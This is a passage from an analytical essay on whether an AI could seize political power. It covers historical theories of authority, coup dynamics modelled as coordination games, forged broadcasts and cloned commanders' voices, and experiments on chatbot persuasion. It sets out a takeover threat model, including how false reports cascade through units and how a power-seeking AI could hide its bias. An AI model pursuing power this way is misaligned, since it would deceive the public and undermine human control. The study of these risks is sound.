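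Hume's essays suggest that an AI would find it difficult to gain political power through a reputation for wisdom alone. He thought that people's affection for a wise ruler has great influence only if the ruler already has a "public character", meaning a recognised public position. He also thought that people are attached to their old institutions, so even a very rich class finds it hard to claim authority if the constitution gives it no share of power. But a class with a small share can gradually expand it, as the House of Commons did in England. By the same reasoning, a minor official role might help an AI more than a worldwide reputation for wisdom.

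Standing also covers only some kinds of orders. In *Of the Origin of Government*, Hume points out that the sultan could take any subject's life but wasn't allowed to impose new taxes, while the king of France could tax as he liked but would have found it dangerous to threaten people's lives. Officials who were used to accepting what an AI said about the budget might still ignore it if it ordered an arrest.

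Rulers can be obeyed without being seen. La Boétie writes that the kings of Assyria appeared in public as seldom as possible so that people would wonder whether they were more than human, and that whole nations obeyed a master they had never seen. A chatbot that millions of people use every day would have trouble staying that mysterious, especially after a few absurd mistakes. Such mistakes could also make people laugh at it, and Arendt thought laughter was the surest way to undermine authority.

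### How many people must a ruler keep loyal?

Even a ruler with undisputed standing has to give people something. La Boétie called this the secret of domination. Five or six men have direct access to the tyrant and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under the six hundred, until millions have some stake in the tyranny. Bodyguards alone offer little protection, and La Boétie says that guards killed more Roman emperors than they saved. Weber similarly thought that a ruler's staff obey partly because they believe in his legitimacy, but also for material reward and social honour.

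*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) turned this old idea into a theory with two quantities. The *selectorate*, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both are large in a democracy, but a military regime's winning coalition may be a few dozen officers.

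The size of a ruler's winning coalition (W) affects what the ruler has to provide. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on staying in power could give 100 supporters $10 million each, which may well buy their loyalty. With 10 million supporters, the same money comes to $100 each, and the ruler would do better to spend it on roads and schools that everyone can use. Leaders with small coalitions therefore tend to hand out private rewards at the public's expense, while those with large coalitions put more effort into good policy.

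The size of the selectorate, S, affects how much each supporter can demand. A general who helps a rival to power can't be sure that the rival will keep him in the new coalition. If the rival chose members at random from the selectorate, the general's chance would be W/S. For a coalition of 100, that is one in two with a selectorate of 200, but one in a thousand with a selectorate of 100,000. In the second case, the general has good reason to stay loyal even if the current ruler is stingy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a larger selectorate creates a norm of loyalty, which lets leaders do less for their supporters and still stay in power.

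Real rivals don't choose supporters at random, and some members of a coalition matter much more than others. Losing the commander of the capital's garrison could be worse than losing fifty provincial governors. Still, the theory shows the difficulty a challenger faces. An AI that wanted to replace a ruler would have to convince people with secure incomes to risk them for its promises. It could offer praise, but a knighthood from someone with no standing is worthless. It could offer money, but it has no treasury, and Hobbes's objection applies to its promises because it is unclear who would make it pay.

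These problems would be much smaller for an AI that already had a finance minister's standing, because it could pay its supporters as ministers do, by telling someone else to transfer the money. It might even outbid human rulers, since it would have no use for personal luxuries and could give all the money to its supporters. Until then, it would need a backer with money or public office.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a dictator would no longer depend on a coalition if obedient AI performed the state's key functions. An AI limited to language couldn't escape that dependence, because it needs a person to carry out every order. It would have to keep the loyalty of clerks, police officers and soldiers whom a dictator with robots could dismiss.

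## What do coups show about words and force?

In a military coup, soldiers must decide within hours whom to obey, usually before they know what other soldiers will do. A small part of an army has sometimes taken over a state in one night, with almost no shooting, after someone read a statement on the radio. If it is ever possible to win control of a state quickly with words, it should be possible during a coup.

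In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He defines an attempt as an explicit action by part of the army, police or security forces to overthrow the government (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). An attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different. By that standard, 238 of the attempts succeeded, about half.

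### Why officers back the likely winner

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes two older accounts of coups that Singh rejects. In the first, a coup is a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins. In the second, it is a violent election in which each side tries to convince the undecided that its cause is right.

Singh argues that a coup is a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers', and they feared starting a civil war. In a 2022 interview with Democracy Paradox, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, he describes officers who backed the side that was starting to win even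 though they preferred the other. Such officers still fear a repeat of the Spanish Civil War, which began with a coup that neither side could finish.

This explains why plotters usually announce on the radio that they have already won and that the army is behind them. If enough officers believe the claim, or think that other officers will, it becomes true. Plotters have little reason to spend the broadcast on the government's crimes, because an officer who agrees with every word may still think the coup will fail.

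### One commander's decision

Suppose a commander must either join a coup or stay loyal to the government, and the numbers below measure how good or bad each outcome would be for the commander. Joining a failed coup is by far the worst outcome, because the commander could face a firing squad.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Commander joins | 20 | −60 |
| Commander stays loyal | −20 | 20 |

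Let *p* be the commander's estimate of the coup's chance of success. Joining is worth 20*p* − 60(1 − *p*) on average, or 80*p* − 60. Staying loyal is worth −20*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 − 40*p*. Joining is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. A commander who estimates a 40% chance will stay loyal. A broadcast that raises the estimate to 70% will lead the commander to join, without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

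Suppose the commander hates the government and would value its fall at an extra 30 points. That adds 30 to both outcomes in the first column, because the commander gains from the plotters' victory with or without having helped, so the threshold is still two thirds. Political beliefs matter only if this commander's unit could change the result, or if the commander cares about having taken part. Most officers command too few troops to change the result alone, which fits what Singh heard in Ghana.

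### Ten units and one false report

Nobody can observe *p*, so commanders estimate it from how many other units they expect to side with the plotters. For example, an army might have ten units, with the plotters commanding unit 1. Units 2 and 3 would each join if they expected at least two other units to back the coup. Unit 4 would need to expect at least three others, unit 5 four, and so on up to unit 10, which would need to expect all nine.

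If everyone knows the truth, the coup stops at unit 1, because units 2 and 3 can each count only one rebel unit. But if the radio falsely announces that unit 10 has joined, units 2 and 3 each count two and join. There are then three real rebel units, which is enough for unit 4 to join, and then unit 5, and so on. Unit 10 joins last, so the false report ends up true.

The commander of unit 10 could stop this by going on air before units 2 and 3 move to say that unit 10 is loyal and still in its barracks. Once those units have moved, the plotters no longer need the lie, because enough units have actually joined to bring in the rest.

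The correction also has to be public. Suppose the commander of unit 10 telephones units 2 and 3 separately to say the report is false, and neither knows about the other's call. Unit 2 now knows the report is false but thinks unit 3 still believes it and will join. With unit 1, that makes two, so unit 2 joins as well. Unit 3 reasons the same way, so both join even though they know the report is false.

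| What units 2 and 3 hear | Other rebel units each expects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | Coup stops at one unit |
| The false report | At least 2 | All ten join |
| The false report, then a private denial | 2 | All ten join |
| The false report, then a public denial | 1 | Coup stops at one unit |

A public denial works because it creates *common knowledge*, something that everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. Singh took much of this part of his argument from the political scientist Michael Chwe, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Common knowledge is why a radio station can be more useful to plotters than an arsenal, and why Singh doubted that Twitter could replace radio. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he says that Twitter spreads information well but privately.

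Tom Davidson says in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a tenth of an army can win if it seizes the main buildings and frightens the key commanders into silence, because the rest of the army then can't find out that they agree with one another. The tenth would lose to a majority that knew it was united.

### Rank, and three nights in Ghana

If information decides coups, people who control it should succeed more often. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) counted 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as chiefs of staff and defence ministers, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts. Other officers, mostly from the middle and lower ranks, succeeded in 29%. Singh's explanation is that senior officers can use their connections and influence to make a coup look finished before it has properly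 begun.

The figures fit his theory but don't prove it. Generals would succeed more often than captains even if coups were decided by fighting, because they command more troops. They may also have the patience to wait for a good moment, while a desperate captain goes ahead at bad odds.

In Ghana in 1978, nearly all of the senior commanders wanted to remove the head of state, General Acheampong, but they couldn't all meet without him unless they had an excuse. He gave them one by sending a general a letter that criticised the command structure. The general called a series of meetings to discuss the letter, and they ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office. Meetings suit plotters because when a senior officer announces that everyone present supports the coup and nobody objects, each person in the room sees all the others accept it.

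Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant, once took power with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. The government broadcast warnings about him and pleaded with people not to cooperate, which helped him by showing every barracks that it was frightened. For him to succeed, most soldiers only had to stay out of the way, which was the safest course for anyone who didn't know how many others were involved.

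A failed attempt in 1967 fits the coordination theory less well. Singh says the plotters nearly won because they controlled the messages and created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from resisting. But the coup collapsed when mid-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz finds it odd to use this as evidence for the theory, since loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. A coordination theorist could answer that the loyal officers must have expected others to back them, but that is hard to check unless someone asked them at the time.

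### Four coups that words helped to stop

In April 1961 four retired French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers with the help of paratroopers. President de Gaulle appeared on television in his old general's uniform and forbade all French citizens, above all soldiers, to obey the generals. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios. Many then disobeyed officers who sympathised with the plot, and the coup collapsed within days. The speech gave the conscripts a legal reason to refuse, and because it was broadcast, each of them knew that the others had heard it too. The conscripts also had guns and far outnumbered the paratroopers, and much of the senior command had already declined to join the coup.

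In February 1981, a lieutenant colonel of the Civil Guard took the Spanish parliament hostage in Madrid, while a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief, spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders, and most of them kept their troops in barracks. He then went on television in uniform to oppose the coup. Singh gave this speech too much credit when he told On the Media that it defeated the coup, since the king had already spoken to the commanders. But each commander knew only what the king had said to him. From the broadcast, they all learned at once where the king stood, and a commander who was wavering could no longer hope that the others had heard something different.

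In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency. They commanded overwhelming force, but they let Boris Yeltsin, the newly elected president of Russia, reach the Russian parliament in Moscow. He made speeches there against the coup while his allies spread stories that officers and soldiers were deserting it in great numbers, which Orbach calls an extensive campaign of misinformation. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey them and cancelled the assault on the parliament. Yeltsin had very few soldiers, so the effect of his words depended mainly on the plotters' fear that their own soldiers would disobey.

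The plotters in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt seized the state broadcaster, as Singh would have advised, but had a newscaster read a statement that no officer had signed. Singh considers this a serious mistake. When a general appears on screen and says he is taking charge, viewers infer that he expects to win, because he will probably die if he fails. They can't infer this from an anonymous statement, since it puts no one at risk.

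The plotters also failed to shut down CNN Türk in time. President Erdoğan appeared on it by phone video call. *Facetiming the Coup* (Healy, 2016), written the next morning, describes him asserting his government's legitimacy and calling people into the streets. Mosques repeated the call, according to Souciant's *The Counterrevolution will be FaceTimed* (2016). Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. CIRSD's *Take to the Streets* recounts that at least one of the plotters was coordinating troop movements on WhatsApp, which works well for giving orders but is a poor way to show a whole army that it has changed sides.

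The phone call alone does not explain why the coup failed. Most of the army had not joined the plot, and police units fought for the government. From the start, officials described the plotters as "traitors" within the army. According to The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed*, this led people to see the coup as a rebellion against the army's own hierarchy. An officer could therefore resist it without feeling disloyal to the army.

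### What the speakers had

All four speakers held a recognised office, which gave them standing to tell soldiers what to do. They also had a channel that people believed. A phone held up to a television camera was enough for Erdoğan, because viewers knew the journalist who was talking to him live. Finally, there were armed people who could act on the message, or whose refusal to act would defeat the other side.

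An older case shows how much the office can matter. In February 1936 junior officers in Japan assassinated several political and military leaders and occupied central Tokyo. On the first day the army's leaders were divided, and the undecided seemed to be leaning towards the rebels. Then the emperor, who rarely intervened in government, ordered the army to put down the uprising. Orbach argues that no one of importance could support the rebels after that, because soldiers on both sides regarded the emperor as divine.

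The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. The claim lost credibility once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, since nobody expected German soldiers to turn against him while he lived. Orbach uses the case to criticise Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter in coups. The case can also be read as a coordination game in which one player's word settles everyone's expectations, though ideology would still determine whose word that is.

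### Grievances and firepower

Singh's critics think he gives too little weight to what happens before the broadcast. Rabinowitz suggests that the regime may lose legitimacy first, so that plotters reach the microphone and find a receptive audience only because much of the army already thinks the regime deserves to fall. In Burkina Faso, for example, officers overthrew two governments within nine months in 2022, each time complaining that the government was losing to jihadists. Yekple and Mitkov (2026) count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025, often with popular support, although about two thirds of Africans say they prefer democracy to any other system.

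Grievances explain why people attempt coups better than they explain which attempts succeed. Many unpopular rulers survive for years because each officer expects the others to defend the ruler. But a grievance that everybody knows about also affects these expectations, because people more readily believe a report that the army has rebelled.

Firepower has a similar double role. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, coups succeed 85% of the time when no one threatens force, usually because the security forces stay united under a senior command. Fewer than 40% succeed when they escalate to more than 1,000 deaths. These figures seem to strongly support Singh, because plotters who have convinced everyone don't need to shoot. They could also mean that plotters with overwhelming strength meet no resistance because their strength is itself a threat,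 even if nobody states it.

Force from outside a country sometimes matters more than what its soldiers expect of one another. Singh himself attributes the failure of an apparent coup in Lesotho to South Africa, a much stronger neighbour, which sent the prime minister home with an escort of armed police.

In the Democracy Paradox interview, Singh says that coups are most likely in poorer countries, in countries with a history of coups, and under regimes that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. An announcement that the army has taken power can persuade a second unit to join in such places, but in a rich and stable democracy an officer who hears it will probably suspect a hoax, and the speaker may be arrested.

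One weakness of Singh's theory is that it can explain too much after the fact. If plotters capture the television station and win, Singh can say they made their victory look inevitable. If they capture it and lose, as in Turkey, he can say they delivered the message badly. His remarks about unsigned statements and missing faces help, because an observer can check for both during the coup, before anyone knows who has won. The theory's best-supported claim is only that undecided soldiers act on what they expect one another to do. How many soldiers are undecided depends on grievances, firepower and law.

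### Cloned voices and forged orders

AI can imitate a general's voice and face, so it could fake the signal that the Turkish plotters failed to send. Forethought suggests that plotters with exclusive access to powerful hacking tools could break into military channels and use them to make a coup look inevitable.

A forged announcement has to convince many people that many others believe it, while a forged order may need to convince only one person. Plotters could use a cloned voice to tell a garrison to remain in barracks until morning. That order is easy to follow and looks harmless, and it may be all the plotters need, since most of Rawlings's opponents lost by waiting.

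But forgery becomes less useful as people learn to expect it. Return to the commander who will join if the chance of success is above two thirds. Suppose the coup will succeed if the chief of the army supports it and fail if not, and that the commander starts with a 30% belief that the chief does. Then the chief's voice comes over the radio, backing the plotters. Plotters who had the chief's support would broadcast such a message 80% of the time. If forgery is hard, plotters without it would manage a convincing fake only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the commander should now be 87% sure of the chief's support:

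(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

If cloning raises the rate of convincing fakes to 40%, the same broadcast raises the commander's estimate only to 46%, well short of the threshold. If it raises the rate to 80%, the broadcast provides no evidence and the estimate stays at 30%.

This suspicion protects governments against forged announcements of victory, but it also harms them. People would doubt a real president who appeared on a phone screen to deny having fled. Plotters could add to the doubt by releasing even a dozen bad imitations, so that people took the real video for another fake. Soldiers would then rely more on what they could see for themselves, such as whose tanks stood outside parliament, and on colleagues they could meet in person. In the four coups above, that would have helped whoever already held the streets.

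Forgery may be most dangerous while people are still learning about it. In the ten-unit example, units 2 and 3 did not believe the report, but each joined because it thought the other did. An officer who recognises that a voice is cloned may still obey it if less careful officers seem likely to. Forged broadcasts stop working only when it is common knowledge that nobody trusts them.

A forger who impersonates the army chief would also have trouble gaining power, because units that believed the imitation would be ready to obey the real chief, who might be loyal to the president.

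Words are most likely to decide a coup when many armed people are undecided and care more about joining the winner than about who wins. Those people must hear from someone whose right to command they recognise, on a channel they trust and expect others to trust, before the other side can answer. What they hear must also fit what they can see. Yeltsin needed very little force because his opponents doubted their own soldiers, but plotters who announce a victory need at least a few troops in the right places. An AI that only produced language could write the announcement and imitate a commander's voice, but it would still depend on people to broadcast the message and supply the first troops.

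## How persuasive is AI in conversation?

Coup plotters can win soldiers over without changing anyone's opinion of the government. Campaigning and fundraising depend more on changing minds, and researchers have measured how well AI does that. In their experiments, a language-only chatbot exchanges typed messages with a person, who then fills in a questionnaire, signs a petition or gives money to charity.

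In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Some theories of political reasoning had suggested that facts would do little to change beliefs tied to a person's identity. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the beliefs weakened even when people thought they were talking to a human, so trust in machines can't be the whole explanation. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

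### What a shift of ten points means

Most of these experiments ask people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. If a conversation raises the average rating from 50 to 60, a shift of ten points, everyone may have moved a little, with most people staying on the same side. The shift therefore doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Other experiments measure the share of people who support a policy, so a ten-point shift is ten more supporters in every hundred people.

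Ratings can also change because people answer the same question twice, or because they have just spent ten minutes chatting with an AI. Researchers therefore compare the people the AI tried to persuade with a control group. An *active control* group also talks with an AI, but about a neutral subject. If ratings rise by 12 points after a political argument and by 2 points after a chat about gardening, the argument was responsible for 10 of the 12 points.

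An active control can't rule out that participants report agreement to please the researchers, because only those who heard the argument know which answer the researchers would like. Checking participants' opinions again months later is a better test, since few would keep pretending for that long.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with very skilled people. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with a partner who argued for a set position. Nobody told the participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.

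| Human persuaders | Experience | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None required | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Won through four rounds of an online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competed at world championships | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |

These leads are large compared with what people achieved. The canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points over the active control, so the AI, with a lead of 5.9 points, was nearly twice as effective. The experts also had good reason to try, since they could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance.

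The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. In an analysis that compared each group only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after. No individual, coached or not, was more persuasive than the AI.

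### More information, faster

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while an elite debater took 95 seconds to send 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. This made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, leaving it as persuasive as the coached debaters.

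The constrained AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated it about 12 points lower both for how much they learned and for the strength of its arguments. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell only about half as much, and the AI seemed more human. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

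A correlation across 13 group averages can't show that the claims caused the persuasion. The limits also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even if claims matter, it isn't clear why. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular reader cares about. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about its contents.

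The rules of the chat somewhat favoured the AI. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Outside the experiments, a campaign worker could paste in prepared answers and send much more. The experiments didn't test speech, but the AI's lead might also be smaller on the telephone, where it could deliver information only as fast as it could speak intelligibly.

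### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports a larger set of experiments on why some AI systems persuade better than others. The experiments tested 19 models, all dating from May 2025 or earlier, on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults.

Training methods mattered more than size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect, but two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to open-source models' initial effect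 of 7.3 points. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

These findings have mixed implications for concentration of power. A company with the best training methods could have an advantage in shaping opinion. But a small group with little computing power could also build a persuasive system and leave out any safeguards that large companies put on their models.

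Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to use *deep canvassing* (sympathetic listening and shared experiences), worked less well than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about the person added only about 0.4 points, which suggests that fears about AI "microtargeting" are exaggerated, at least for a single conversation.

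In the *Science* experiments, conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, but those experiments were much smaller than the *Science* ones and less able to detect small differences.

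The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI using every effective technique would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

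The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the study, suggests that the falsehoods may arise because a model that keeps producing claims eventually runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material.

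Listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the later experiments with experts, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The accuracy of a persuasive AI therefore depends mostly on the people who build and run it.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. Also in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments from three national elections in *Nature*. They randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American experiment, held before the 2024 presidential election,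 used three rounds of messages and moved support by about two to three points on a 100-point scale.

The chatbots had more effect on opponents of the candidate they argued for than on people who already supported that candidate. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one participant in 25 in the United States reported a change in voting intention, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland.

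Part of the difference may be that Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. Earlier campaign experiments found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. If so, a chatbot would be most useful to a little-known candidate and least useful against a ruler whom voters have known for years.

Comparing a new experiment with old advertisements is risky because the participants and questions differ. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le made a more direct comparison, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a persuasive video of 30 to 60 seconds, or an unrelated video. The subject was whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges offer to residents. The persuasive video increased support by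 13.5 percentage points, while four leading models increased it by an average of 20.3.

Their comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page. They had to use an estimate from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. By that estimate, the video moved 5.9 people in a hundred, and the chatbots moved 13.6.

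Neither comparison accounts for time or cost. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, while an advertisement lasts a minute at most and can reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

Chen and colleagues also cast some doubt on the idea that facts are what persuade people. In their experiments, instructing models to use information didn't make them more persuasive overall. It helped Anthropic's Claude models but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 points to 11. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers did not move people more than others, but those that suggested a concrete action did. The researchers didn't randomly assign these features, so people who were already being persuaded may have received more suggestions about what to do. Still, the number of claims may matter less for some models and questions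 than it did for the British policy issues.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion has political effects only if people act on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants talk to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They then gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

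Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

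However, across the AI models and instructions in the first experiment, the effect on opinions was almost unrelated to the effect on signing, with a correlation of 0.05. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but of the eight strategies it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. An exploratory analysis suggests that the two effects differed because opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

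The information explanation may therefore not apply to actions. In the donation experiment, researchers asked participants about seven ways of encouraging a donation, from stirring emotions to helping them plan what to do, and participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all of them. The AI may have used every method better, or people who felt convinced may just have rated it highly on everything.

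Someone seeking power may gain more by getting sympathisers to act than by converting opponents. A movement with a million passive supporters, for example, could gain more from persuading some of them to turn up than from slightly softening its opponents' views. But turning up at a demonstration is much harder than signing a petition online, and these experiments don't show how much AI's persuasive effect would shrink.

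### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades within a month. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion that GPT-4o produced remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters lasted that long.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, questioning 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (between 0.4 and 3.3, allowing for the margin of error). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later.

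A single conversation is most valuable shortly before a decision. Persuading voters in the last week of a campaign could matter even if they forget most of the argument months later. Rulers who depended on persuasion to stay in office would have to keep persuading the same people. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or make listeners impatient.

### Does it help to know that the speaker is AI?

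Many proposed laws require companies to label AI-generated text, partly to make readers more careful with it. Experiments on such labels gave mixed results, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field. In one experiment, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated, but in another, the label made little difference to how persuasive people found messages that fitted their personality.

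Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans the same AI-written messages about four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though almost everyone in the AI group believed theirs. The topics were fairly obscure, such as payments to student athletes, and people might be more suspicious of an AI that argued about something they cared about deeply.

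Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. This suggests that being seen as a machine makes a chatbot slightly less persuasive, but that good arguments can outweigh this disadvantage.

People's beliefs about what an AI is trying to do may affect its persuasiveness more than the fact that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in which a chatbot was less persuasive when it was disclosed that it intended to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar drop when people think the model is politically biased. But neither kind of warning makes people immune, since the voters in the *Nature* study knew the chatbot's purpose and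 still shifted their views.

An AI that sought influence would therefore have little need to pretend to be human. It would have more reason to hide whose side it was on, and so would an owner who used a popular chatbot to help a candidate.

### What the experiments leave out

The participants had agreed to take part in paid research. In the *Science* study, they could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven. Even so, they had set aside time to read what the chatbot wrote, which few people do for a political message that arrives while they are busy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that found little effect.

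No one argued for the other side during these conversations. In an election, a voter who talks to one party's chatbot also hears from the other party, newspapers and relatives. If both parties had equally good AI, much of the advantage might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying both could still favor one party by deciding which positions its models would argue for.

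The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than a champion debater, because the listener already trusts them. A chatbot that someone has consulted every day for years might gain some of the same trust, but a 14-minute conversation with an unfamiliar partner can't measure its effect.

Finally, participants had little to lose by agreeing with the AI. Donors gave up at most a few pounds of bonus money, and petition signers had to give only their name and email address. A civil servant who leaks a document risks their career, and an officer who joins a failed coup may be executed, so either might be convinced by everything an AI wrote and still not act.

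## Can AI persuasion move a whole electorate?

Many people change their views somewhat after arguing about politics with a chatbot for 15 minutes, but most voters never have such a conversation. In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much a biased chatbot changes people's political views when they use it for their own purposes. They published the results that November in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

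### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled to use a custom-built chatbot with the usual features of products such as ChatGPT. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it and received small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

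For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant could raise UBI only when a conversation was already on a related subject, such as jobs or taxes, and then only for a sentence or two. Everyone else used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, one group of 632 of these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

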